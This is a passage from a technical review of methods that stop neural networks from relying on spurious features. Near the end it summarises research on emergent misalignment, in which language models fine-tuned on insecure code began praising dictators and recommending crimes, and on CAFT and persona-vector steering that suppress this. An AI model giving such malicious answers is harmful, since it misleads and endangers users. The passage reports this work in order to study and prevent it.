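Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that the simple feature is sometimes the core one, so they use validation accuracy to choose what the sieve erases. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that training favours the spurious feature in one simple setting, but it describes the general assumption that such features are learned faster or have simpler representations as "tenuous".

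### Which layer to attach the extra loss to

Kulkarni and colleagues attach their auxiliary predictors after the last shared layer, as do Sheth and Kahou, while the sieve works earlier in the network. Measurements inside networks give some support to both choices. Tiwari and Shenoy trained linear classifiers on each layer of a network that had learned from the paired digits and vehicles. After ordinary training, the classifiers could partly recover the type of vehicle from the early layers but not from the later ones, so the network had extracted some of this complex feature and then discarded it.

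Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found a similar pattern with a more direct method. They divided each network into six blocks and trained two copies side by side, one on clean images and the other on images with a spurious feature. Some blocks were common to both copies and learned only from one of the two kinds of data, while the rest adapted to the other kind. This separates two ways in which a block can do damage:

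- It can encode the spurious feature. If errors fall when the block learns from clean images, while the blocks around it still learn from spurious ones, the block was helping them to use that feature.
- It can forget the core feature. If errors remain when the block learns from spurious images, although the blocks around it learn from clean ones, the block was failing to pass on what they needed.

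Across four architectures and three datasets, early blocks mostly encoded spurious features and late blocks mostly lost core ones, though no single block accounted for all the damage. This suggests using an early auxiliary loss to erase easy features, as the sieve does, and a late one to preserve core features, for example by predicting concepts. But the locations varied widely. The dataset and architecture together explained 87% of the variation in where fine-tuned networks encoded the spurious feature, so Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend choosing layers separately for each case.

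Spurious features can appear too early in a network for a sieve to remove them cleanly. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests networks that learn to recognise sounds from a few examples, with background noises that correlate with the classes. In a small network with four convolutional stages, changing the backgrounds lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points at every stage, including the first. In a deeper network, accuracy fell less in the middle layers than at the end, where it fell by about 10 points. An auxiliary predictor on a middle layer would therefore detect only part of the network's final reliance on the backgrounds.

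Losses can also be attached to several layers at once. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, first train a teacher network on a small set of medical images chosen to be free of the spurious feature. A student network then learns from a large biased dataset. They attach a simple classifier to each of several layers in both networks, and the student's loss includes the difference between the two networks' class probabilities at each of these layers. This reduced reliance on spurious features more than matching only the final outputs did.

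Boland and colleagues also found that features spread across the whole image and features confined to one place affected different layers. Matching the teacher at many depths avoids the need to guess the right layer, and it needs no labels for the spurious feature in the large dataset. However, it requires the small unbiased dataset and a teacher that has learned the core feature from it.

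## Raising sensitivity to relevant features while lowering it to spurious ones

A penalty on a spurious feature relies on the label loss to keep the network sensitive to other features. In the toy model, the penalty on the collar slope is zero for 4c, but it is also zero for a model that always outputs 0, and only the label loss rules that model out. If the labels are few or noisy, the penalty can also reduce sensitivity to relevant features. Some methods therefore add a second term that rewards reliance on those features.

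### Concept masks for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into a grid of patches and combines information from all of them. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, fine-tune such networks to rely on named parts of an object and to ignore the rest of the picture. They generate a mask of the relevant patches automatically:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird.
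2. GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, searches for each concept in 30 pictures of the class. A concept stays on the list if it turns up in more than 15% of them. (A further test, of how well the outlines cover the object, removed nothing.) This left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes.
3. GroundedSAM outlines the remaining concepts in each training picture, and the mask is the area inside any of the outlines.

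Nobody has to mark pixels, but what counts as relevant now depends on the language model. Elisha and colleagues give water as an example of useful evidence for a duck, but in Waterbirds a water background is the spurious feature. If the language model associates a spurious feature with a class, the mask may preserve the network's sensitivity to it.

Training compares the mask with a relevance map, which gives each patch a value Φ between 0 and 1 for its contribution to the class score. A procedure computes the map by passing the score back through the layers and dividing it at each step among the patches that contributed. Relevance is therefore a share of the score rather than a derivative. For a blonde person with a bare neck, the model c + 3s gives a score of 4, of which hair contributes 1 and the neck 3. In a linear model like this one, a feature's contribution is the slope times the feature's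 value, but in a deep network it can differ from that product.

One loss term raises relevance in the set S of patches inside the mask, and the other lowers it in the set B of patches outside:

L_concept = −(1/|S|) Σ_{p in S} log Φₚ

L_background = −(1/|B|) Σ_{p in B} log(1 − Φₚ)

A patch with a relevance of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the first sum if it lies inside the mask, and 2.30 to the second if it lies outside. Each term averages over its own region, so a large background doesn't outweigh a small beak. The full loss is

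L = 0.8(0.5 L_concept + 1.2 L_background) + 0.2 L_class

L_class is the usual classification error, except that it uses the class the network predicts instead of the true label. It is meant to keep the network's predictions stable while the relevance map changes.

### What each term contributes

Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned on only 1,500 pictures, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. They then tested the networks on five benchmarks that differ from the training data:

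- ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard ImageNet networks misclassify.
- ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses, against varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints.
- ImageNet-R contains artworks, cartoons and sculptures.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches.
- SI-Score contains synthetic pictures that vary an object's location, rotation and size.

The table gives the accuracy of one vision transformer, ViT-B, after training with and without each term. The SI-Score column averages the results for location, rotation and size.

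| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | SI-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 42.7% |
| All terms | 82.6% | 24.1% | 42.3% | 36.3% | 36.3% | 49.0% |
| No background term | 82.5% | 19.1% | 41.7% | 35.1% | 36.3% | 45.2% |
| No concept term | 81.3% | 24.1% | 42.1% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 48.7% |
| No classification term | 79.8% | 18.0% | 39.7% | 34.3% | 34.8% | 46.3% |

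Suppressing the background accounts for most of the improvement on ImageNet-A and SI-Score. Without the background term, the gain on ImageNet-A falls from eight points to three. The concept term adds almost nothing on these two benchmarks, but it provides most of the gain on artworks and all of it on sketches, where there is often little background to suppress. It also protects ordinary accuracy, which drops slightly if fine-tuning only teaches the network to ignore the background. On ObjectNet, either term alone achieves nearly the full gain.

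Small differences in the table may not mean much. Standard deviations across five random choices of training classes were as high as 0.8 points, and the full method's accuracy with ViT-B on ImageNet-A ranges from 24.1% to 27.9% across the study's experiments.

The network seems to have learned something more general than the parts of particular objects. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.3 points for classes in the fine-tuning set and by 8.0 points for the other classes. On sketches, the gains were 2.4 and 0.8 points, so the improvement transferred less well to the other classes.

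Naming concepts contributed less to this than one would expect from the method's name. In an experiment where Elisha and colleagues replaced the concept masks with outlines of the whole object, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 26.1% to 24.1% on ImageNet-A and from 42.3% to 41.7% on ObjectNet. The difference was larger on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where whole-object masks lowered accuracy to 80.3% and concept masks raised it to 82.6%. The ablations do not include randomly placed masks, which would show how much a mask helps regardless of what it covers.

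Noise in the concept list reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from about 28% to 24.6% with a stricter filter that left 694 concepts, and to 25.1% with a looser one that left 2,435. It was 26.0% with no filter, so accuracy doesn't rise or fall steadily with the filter's strictness. GroundedSAM also misses very small parts, such as the beak of a distant bird, and cannot outline a concept like "aggressive behaviour" for a lion. In specialised fields such as medical imaging, the language model may not produce the right concepts. And because a mask only selects regions of an image, it cannot separate an object's shape from its colour or texture, a limitation RRR also had on coloured digits.

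### Edited answers for a reward model

In text, the same words carry both relevant and irrelevant properties, so there is no background to mask. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead edit the training examples. They work with reward models, which score answers to a prompt to guide a chatbot's training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers, one of which is labeled "better". If the better answers also tend to be longer or more neatly formatted, the reward model may reward length and formatting, and the chatbot will learn to produce them.

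Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of pairs to the training data:

- In a causal pair, a language model has rewritten an answer to make it better or worse in one relevant attribute, such as factual accuracy. The reward model should give the better version a higher score.
- In a neutral pair, two existing answers appear under an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the reward model should score them equally.

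Srivastava and colleagues also tried a more obvious neutral pair, one answer written in two styles, but a rewrite meant to change only the style can also change the content. Their default pairs avoid this problem and don't require anyone to list the spurious attributes in advance.

Let Δ be the score of the first answer minus that of the second. The model's probability that the first is better is σ(Δ), where σ is the usual S-shaped function. If the first answer is the better one, the loss is −log σ(Δ), which falls as Δ grows. For a tie, it is

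−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] ≈ log 2 + Δ²/8 for small Δ

This is smallest when Δ = 0. It acts much like the squared penalties on slopes, but applies to the difference between two actual answers instead of an infinitesimal change.

Both kinds of pair are necessary because a rewrite that makes an answer clearer often makes it longer too. Suppose the reward is a·c + b·s, where c is now the clarity of an answer and s is its length. If the rewrite increases both by 1, the difference in reward is Δ = a + b, so training on the causal pair can't separate the effect of clarity from that of length. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, clarity makes neither one better, so only length affects the difference in reward. Then Δ = b, and training the model to score the answers equally pushes b towards zero.

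This argument assumes that the model treats length the same way under both questions. A large reward model could instead learn to ignore length only when an answer is off-topic. Nothing in the loss prevents this, and whether it happens has to be tested.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 pairs, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor. They tested the models on RewardBench, where the model must pick the better of two answers, and on reWordBench, which alters those examples in ways that should not affect the choice, such as paraphrases, typos and added quotation marks. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other questions. These results are for models based on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly.

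| Training | UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome lost about half a point on data like the training set but gained much more elsewhere. Most of its advantage over RRM on RewardBench came from safety questions (87.1% to 74.7%) and reasoning questions (94.4% to 87.3%). When each answer was scored separately, Crome still did better than RRM on average but scored 3.3 points lower on difficult chat questions.

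The reWordBench figures partly reflect a better model overall. From the original examples to the altered ones, accuracy fell by a relative 19.8% with Crome and 21.5% with RRM, so the drop shrank only a little. Training on causal pairs alone did worse than every version with neutral pairs, which is better evidence that the ties matter.

Some of the gain also depends on which model makes the edits. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B as editor, the advantage over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 points on reWordBench. Editing requires several language-model calls for each original pair, and imperfect edits add noise to the labels.

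Selecting a chatbot's answers by reward is a harder test, because it favours any answer that the reward model overrates. Srivastava and colleagues had a chatbot write several answers to each harmful request and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. With 32 answers to choose from, the selected answer was harmful 39.4% of the time with Crome, compared with 42.1% with the standard reward model. Crome's rate still rose with the number of answers, from 32.2% when there were only two.

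### When the two directions overlap

A layer may represent a wanted and a spurious feature along directions that partly coincide, and then no training objective can fully separate them. Let w be the wanted direction and v the spurious one, both of length 1, and let r = w · v be the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a linear head g, also of length 1, reads the layer and has no sensitivity to the spurious feature, so that g · v = 0. As with the misaligned direction earlier, w splits into rv and a perpendicular part √(1 − r²)u, where u has length 1. The sensitivity to the wanted feature is therefore

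g · w = √(1 − r²)(g · u)

The head keeps at most a fraction √(1 − r²) of the sensitivity it would have if it pointed along w, and it reaches that maximum when g = u.

A longer head can restore the lost sensitivity, but it also amplifies noise. If the activations contain noise of equal variance in every direction, that noise adds variance to the output in proportion to the squared length of g. To be fully sensitive to the wanted feature, g must have a length of at least 1/√(1 − r²).

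| Cosine r | Wanted sensitivity kept at length 1 | Output noise variance at full sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.1 times |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 5.3 times |

A moderate overlap therefore does little harm. At r = 0.9, however, either the head loses more than half of its sensitivity to the relevant feature or the standard deviation of its noise more than doubles. Changing the earlier layers to represent the features along more distinct directions would avoid this tradeoff.

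### Estimating both directions together

The cosine r measures how closely the two directions align in the layer, not how strongly the features correlate in the training data. Hair colour and collars could lie along perpendicular directions even if blonde people almost never wear collars. In that case, removing the true collar direction would leave the hair-colour direction intact, but the correlation makes the collar direction hard to find.

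Suppose c and s occupy separate axes and agree in 90% of photographs, which gives them a correlation of 0.8. A common approach, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict collars, removes the direction the classifier uses from the activations, and repeats this until collars are no longer predictable. Even if the first round removes s exactly, hair colour still predicts collars because the two are correlated, so the next round removes hair colour.

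Another method, LEACE, prevents every linear classifier from predicting the spurious label in a single step. In this example, it leaves the combination c − 0.8s, whose covariance with s is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. A head that uses this combination has a negative slope in s, so it treats a collar as evidence for blonde hair, which reverses the original bias.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, observed this reversal on Waterbirds. After LEACE, accuracy was 61% for one type of bird on its usual background and 91% for the same type on the unusual one. Their own method, joint subspace estimation (JSE), fits two classifiers at once, one for the main label and one for the spurious label, and requires their directions to be perpendicular. Each feature may occupy several directions, so the procedure has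 two nested loops:

1. Fit the pair of classifiers, remove the main-task direction temporarily, and repeat until no main-task directions remain.
2. Take the spurious direction found at that point and remove it permanently. Restore the main-task directions and start again.

A direction counts as spurious only if it predicts the spurious label better than guessing does, and better than it predicts the main label. In the example, the second condition keeps the hair direction from counting as spurious, because that direction predicts hair colour better than it predicts collars. The collar direction meets the condition because it predicts collars better than hair colour, even though collars may help to predict hair.

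Holstege and colleagues removed the directions from the last layer of trained networks, then fitted a new linear head. The table shows worst-group accuracy on balanced test data. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious feature is a pair of exclamation marks. The main and spurious labels agreed in 90% of training examples, except in the first row, where they agreed in half of them.

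| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no correlation | 87.3% | 81.3% | 81.5% |
| Standard training | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

JSE removed the effect of the correlation entirely on Waterbirds and recovered about three-quarters of the loss on CelebA, but LEACE did better on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning BERT made the two features overlap in its activations, which would break JSE's assumption that their directions are perpendicular.

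They also tested whether the methods leave wanted features intact. They trained BERT only on sentences without the exclamation marks, so it had no reason to rely on them, and a good removal method should not change its accuracy. JSE left it unchanged, while the other methods reduced it more as the correlation in the data used to find the directions grew stronger.

When the true directions in artificial data were 75 degrees apart, a mild overlap (cosine 0.26), JSE removed a little of the wanted feature and left a little of the spurious one. Small samples caused more trouble when the correlation was high, because there were too few exceptions to the correlation to separate the features, and chance patterns in the data tilted the estimated directions. INLP instead got worse with more data, because a larger sample made it easier to detect that the wanted feature predicts the spurious label.

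### Finding out which concepts to suppress

JSE requires labels for the spurious feature, so someone must already know what it is. In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) search for spurious features in a bank of 224 concepts, including colours, textures and household objects. An image generator produces 200 pictures of each concept, and a linear classifier turns each set into a concept direction v.

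The search relies on the idea that a spurious feature helps in some parts of the data and not in others. A bed may be a good sign of a cat among indoor photographs but useless among outdoor ones, whereas the shape of a cat helps in both. Wu and colleagues therefore cluster the images of each class by their activations and the predictions of an ordinary network, and combine clusters from different classes into "environments". For each environment j, they compute the gradient Mⱼ of the loss with respect to the weights that produce a class's score. The dot product v · Mⱼ measures how training on that environment alone would change the class's reliance on the concept. The variance

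S = Varⱼ(v · Mⱼ)

is large if different environments would push that reliance by different amounts. Wu and colleagues call S "concept sensitivity", although it measures how unstable a concept's contribution is, not how strongly the output responds to it.

If "bed" has a high S for cats, training blends pictures of beds into photographs of dogs and keeps the label "dog", so that beds stop being a sign of a cat. Each round of training recomputes S, so the choice of concepts can change as the network changes.

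The table compares the method with standard training and with the best of eleven other methods on each dataset. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs that appear with different objects in training and testing, and FMoW contains satellite images from different continents. The first three rows give worst-group accuracy. The figure for ISIC, a dataset of skin lesions, is the chance that the network scores a melanoma higher than a benign lesion, so guessing would give 50%.

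| Dataset | Standard training | Best other method | Discover and Cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 66.0% | 73.5% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| FMoW | 32.3% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| ISIC | 36.4% | 45.5% | 55.1% |

The gain on MetaShift is substantial. On ISIC, standard training did worse than guessing because the test set reverses the spurious correlations, but even the corrected network did only slightly better. For the Waterbirds result, training also used group labels to give rare examples more weight.

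The concepts the search flagged were often sensible. For skin lesions, the top three were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained", which resemble the gel bubbles, rulers and ink marks in the photographs. The concept bank doesn't need to contain the exact spurious feature. After Wu and colleagues removed "bed" and "sofa" from the bank, the search flagged "bedrooms" instead, and worst-group accuracy on MetaShift fell by only 0.2 points.

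Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the search still needs exceptions in the data. It cannot flag beds, for example, if every cat in the training set is on one. It could also flag a core feature by mistake if that feature is visible in some environments and hidden in others, so a high S justifies inspecting a concept but doesn't prove that it is spurious.

### When one shortcut replaces another

Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the concepts once, at the start of training. On FMoW and ISIC, this did worse than blending in concepts at random. The model stopped relying on the chosen concepts but could come to rely more on others. According to *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), Li and colleagues had also found in 2023 that reducing one shortcut increases dependence on others. Researchers call this the Whac-A-Mole effect.

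The toy model shows how this can happen. Add a second spurious feature t, which is +1 for a person with earrings and −1 for one without, and suppose that c, s and t agree in every training photograph. Any weights that add up to 4 then fit perfectly, and gradient descent from zero reaches equal weights of 4/3. If a penalty removes s, the smallest weights that still fit are 2 on c and 2 on t, so the weight on earrings rises by half. The table gives the scores for a blonde person, which should be positive.

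| Misleading features | No penalty | Penalty on s | Penalties on s and t |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Collar only | 1.33 | 4 | 4 |
| No earrings only | 1.33 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | −1.33 | 0 | 4 |

Penalising s lowers the score for blonde people with bare necks and no earrings. But it raises the lowest score in the column from −1.33 to 0, because that score belonged to the people for whom both features mislead.

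*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a similar result for a linear model that learns from edited examples, such as photographs with a new background and the same label. As the edits cover more shortcuts, accuracy in some groups can fall, but worst-group accuracy never does. Deep networks trained on synthetic and real images followed the same pattern. If the main goal is worst-group accuracy, these results answer the worry that correcting only some shortcuts is worse than correcting none. Anyone concerned with a particular group still has to check its accuracy separately.

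The guarantee depends on the edits preserving the label. In Alavi's setting, an automatic checker tests each edit for this, but it sometimes accepts one that doesn't. For example, an edit that turns blonde hair dark but keeps the label "blonde" trains the network to ignore hair colour. With noisy training data, the model can tolerate a limited rate of such mistakes, and the limit rises as the edits cover more shortcuts. With noiseless data, a single mistake can make the model ignore the core feature.

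## Removing a concept while a language model is fine-tuned

Edited examples can teach a network to ignore a feature, but a developer may have no way to make them. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) change the network's activations during training instead of the data. In their method, CAFT, they look for the directions that a language model would use for an unwanted solution and remove them from the activations while the model learns. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

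The method is meant for faults that are hard to correct with more data. A developer who sees a model misbehave can usually add training examples of the right behaviour. But a model might behave well in tests and badly once it is in use, in which case testing would not reveal the fault.

### Finding the directions

To build a concept activation vector, researchers choose a concept and then find its direction. CAFT reverses this order by starting with directions, and a person then decides what each one encodes. Casademunt and colleagues tried two sources of directions.

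The first method is principal component analysis. Researchers do a trial run in which they fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way, run texts through the copy and the original, and subtract the original's activations from the copy's. The first principal component is the direction along which these differences vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. A researcher reads the texts with the highest and lowest values along each component and picks out the unwanted components.

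The second source is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

a ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j and zⱼ is the feature's strength. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. For example, *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) uses a dictionary of 8,192 directions, of which only 64 are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). Because so few are active at once, a single feature often corresponds to something a person can name. Researchers identify what it corresponds to by reading the texts in which the feature is strongest.

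Neither method requires examples of the unwanted behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues used only the training data and the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts.

### Why the finished model needs no intervention

For a single unwanted direction v of length 1, CAFT replaces each activation a during training with

a′ = a − (a · v)v

With several directions, it removes the component in the whole subspace that they span. The projection also changes the gradient of the loss L. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is

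∇ₐL = ∇ₐ′L − (∇ₐ′L · v)v

which has no component along v. The later layers therefore cannot use the concept, at least along v, and the earlier layers receive no signal to strengthen or weaken it.

In the toy model of hair and collars, let the activation be (c, s) and the output a·c + b·s, with both weights starting at zero. If we project out v = (0, 1) during training, the output is a·c, and training raises a to 4. The gradient for b is the error multiplied by an input of zero, so b never changes. When the projection is switched off, the collar signal s returns, but its weight is still zero, so the output is 4c.

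The result is different if the model relied on collars before fine-tuning. If b started at 1, it stays at 1, and the finished model is 4c + s. In this example, CAFT stops fine-tuning from adding reliance on the concept but doesn't remove reliance that was already there. In a real network, the later layers also have to handle a component that was missing throughout fine-tuning, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

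### Cues that are always right in training

Casademunt and colleagues tested CAFT on two tasks in which the spurious cue agrees with the right answer in every training example, as collars do in the toy model:

- In the pronoun task, the model completes a sentence with the pronoun that fits grammatically. In the training sentences, this pronoun also matches the stereotype for the person's profession.
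- In the double multiple-choice task, the model sees two questions with two sets of answers and has to ignore one of them. The questions cover topics such as sports, sentiment and grammar, and the training data don't reveal which of the two matters.

The test data reverse the cue, so a model that relies on it can score far below chance. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models failed on the pronoun task and on most pairs of question topics.

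For the pronouns, the researchers removed directions related to gender and profession. For the double questions, they removed directions related to the topic the model should ignore. In some settings, accuracy rose from near 0% to near 100%, a much larger gain than most corrections of image classifiers achieve. The method required no exceptions in the data because a person who knew which topic was irrelevant supplied the missing information.

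Sparse autoencoders gave better results than principal components on these tasks, but some settings still failed. In one, the model had to distinguish a question about subject-verb agreement from a question about pronouns, and the researchers could not isolate features for these related grammatical concepts. Removing a direction that the model uses for both questions would damage the wanted skill along with the unwanted one. One way to avoid this is to assign concepts to separate parts of the network before training starts.

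### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the data never mention. Betley and colleagues found an example in 2025, summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, a language model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. This effect is called emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

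Such data are underspecified in the same way as the photographs of collars. They are consistent with both a model that writes bad code but is otherwise harmless and a model that is malicious about everything.

Casademunt and colleagues found directions that were active on text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. Removing principal components of this kind during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers 18-fold for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold for Mistral-Small-24B, and the models could still write insecure code. Removing directions from sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. Misaligned answers were uncommon even without these removals, so the ratios are based on few of them. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), Betley and colleagues found that this Qwen model gave misaligned answers 4.7% of the time.

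Casademunt and colleagues compared the CAFT models with models trained on fewer examples of insecure code. At the same level of code vulnerability, the CAFT models were much less misaligned, which suggests that the projection did not work simply by making the models learn less. Directions that a researcher had interpreted and selected also worked better than random directions, and better than the top-ranked directions used without interpretation. Interpretation therefore contributes to the result, but it takes a lot of work, and automatic labelling was not yet as good.

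### Adding the unwanted direction instead

Also in 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed doing the opposite. Their method, preventative steering, adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how to find the direction, which is called a persona vector. The model answers the same questions twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful. The vector e is the average activation over the evil answers minus the average over the helpful ones, much like the pattern-based directions for image concepts. During training, each activation becomes

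a′ = a + αe

where α is the steering strength.

A small example shows why this can protect a model. Suppose that the activation's component along the misalignment direction is m, which starts at 0, and that the training texts are easiest to predict when this component is 3. If training adds a constant α, the loss is

(m + α − 3)²

This is smallest when m = 3 − α. Once the constant is gone, the model is left with that value of m.

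| During training | m in the finished model |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 3 |
| α = 3 | 0 |
| α = 5 | −2 |
| α = −1 | 4 |
| Component removed by projection | 0 |

With α = 3, steering alone is enough to fit the data, so the weights don't have to change. With α = 5, steering overshoots, and training changes the weights to counteract the excess. With α = −1, which steers away from misalignment, the weights have to make up for what steering removes. Projection leaves m at 0 because m receives no gradient.

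Experiments broadly follow this pattern. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on openly malicious answers and had another model rate how evil the fine-tuned model was, from 0 to 100. Without steering, it scored 91.7. Steering lowered the score to 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. At strength 2, the gradient along the evil direction changed sign, as it does in the example when α exceeds 3. Steering also weakened the trait in models that already had it. Steering with a random vector of the same length gave almost no protection.

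The protection was not very selective, as it also suppressed much of a harmless behavior. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, ordinary training produced a model that wrote 99.4% of its letters as capitals. With steering at strength 2, the model wrote 50.8% as capitals.

Drake and Eberstadt instead steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model away from misalignment while fine-tuning it on harmful medical advice. Its rate of misaligned answers to general questions rose from 24% to 50%. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 19% to 28%. Steering with random directions of the same size caused no increase. Subtracting the direction for a bad trait during training may therefore make the resulting model worse.

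Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use this reversal deliberately. They work with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. If the better answers also happen to be more cheerful, steering towards cheerfulness during training keeps the model from learning it, and steering away teaches the model more of it. They can also subtract a cheerfulness score s from the reward r:

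r′ = r − λs

In a test, a model learned five traits, such as overconfidence, from data altered for 5% of the prompts. Both steering and the corrected reward substantially reduced the traits. Deleting the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable when the trait was diffuse.

### Activations or gradients

Oddly, removing a direction and adding it both prevent misalignment. One explanation is that the two sometimes have the same effect. Activations have no natural zero point, so setting a component to zero can raise it. If activations on ordinary text have a component of −2 along the misalignment direction, projection adds 2 to it, just as steering with α = 2 would. The persona vector study raised this objection to CAFT, and a reader of Casademunt and colleagues' online summary repeated it.

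In reply, Casademunt and colleagues separated the two effects of the projection. In one version, they subtracted the component from the activations but treated it as a constant when computing gradients, so the gradient along v still reached the earlier layers. In the other, they left the activations alone and removed only the gradient along v. They also tried plain steering with the average component that CAFT removes. Subtracting this average from every activation imitates the shift that CAFT makes, while adding it shifts the activations the opposite way. The two models gave opposite answers:

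| Intervention during training | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Change activations only | Slightly weaker than CAFT | No reduction in misalignment |
| Remove gradients only | Did not work | Most of CAFT's effect |
| Constant shift that helped | Same direction as CAFT's | Opposite direction |

In the first model, CAFT seems to be a form of preventative steering. In the second, its shift appears to point away from misalignment, which should, if anything, do harm, so the blocked gradient must account for the benefit. The evidence for the steering explanation is incomplete, because the constant shift came close to the full effect only when it was three to five times larger than CAFT's average shift.

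Other attempts to block only the gradient have failed. Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the evil direction at every layer, and after one pass through the malicious data the model scored 89.6, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training. When they instead forced the component to point away from the trait, the model scored 0.5, but doing this for longer made it incoherent. Nadaf used a related method that prevented certain weight matrices from changing along a misalignment subspace. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

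When the gradient along one direction is blocked, a model can still learn the same behavior through other directions. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that in the model where blocking worked, there may have been no other misaligned direction easy enough to learn. The type of data may also matter. Malice is only one possible explanation for insecure code, but the answers in Grant and colleagues' data are openly malicious, so any model that predicts them well has to represent malice somehow.

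### Later tests of the projection

Drake and Eberstadt repeated the projection on the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-32B, using a single direction derived from the model's own misaligned answers. They fine-tuned it on insecure code with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, versus 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, versus 10.4% with the random direction, so it kept most of the narrow skill. Two further runs also showed less misalignment than their random controls. This is good independent support for CAFT, though the reduction is only threefold.

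Nadaf obtained a larger reduction, but with a greater loss of the behavior being trained. He found a misalignment subspace in Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning. The model read the same answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, so the difference in activations reflected only the description. Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving bad advice in the domain it was training on, and its score for this narrow task fell from 0.90 to 0.

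Nadaf cautions that both results come from the same ratings of how aligned an answer is, so anything that improved every answer would produce both. Still, the loss is plausible, because removal can only be selective if the wanted skill doesn't depend on the concept. Giving reckless advice is itself an example of the trait that the subspace encodes, whereas a model can write insecure code without malice.

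The timing of the removal also matters. When Nadaf applied the projection to a model that had already finished ordinary fine-tuning, it removed only 36% of the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt lowered it from 21% to 10% by removing a finished model's own direction at selected layers. Both reductions are much smaller than removal during training can achieve in Nadaf's setting, which suggests that a finished model expresses the behaviour through other directions too.

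### Leaving the removal switched on

Mu and Chen adapted the idea to hospital notes. Their network predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital, and it can pick up on templates, separators and standard phrases that reflect local paperwork. A language model reads the texts that activate each sparse-autoencoder feature and marks the features it considers artefacts. Mu and Chen then replace each activation with

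a′ = a − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

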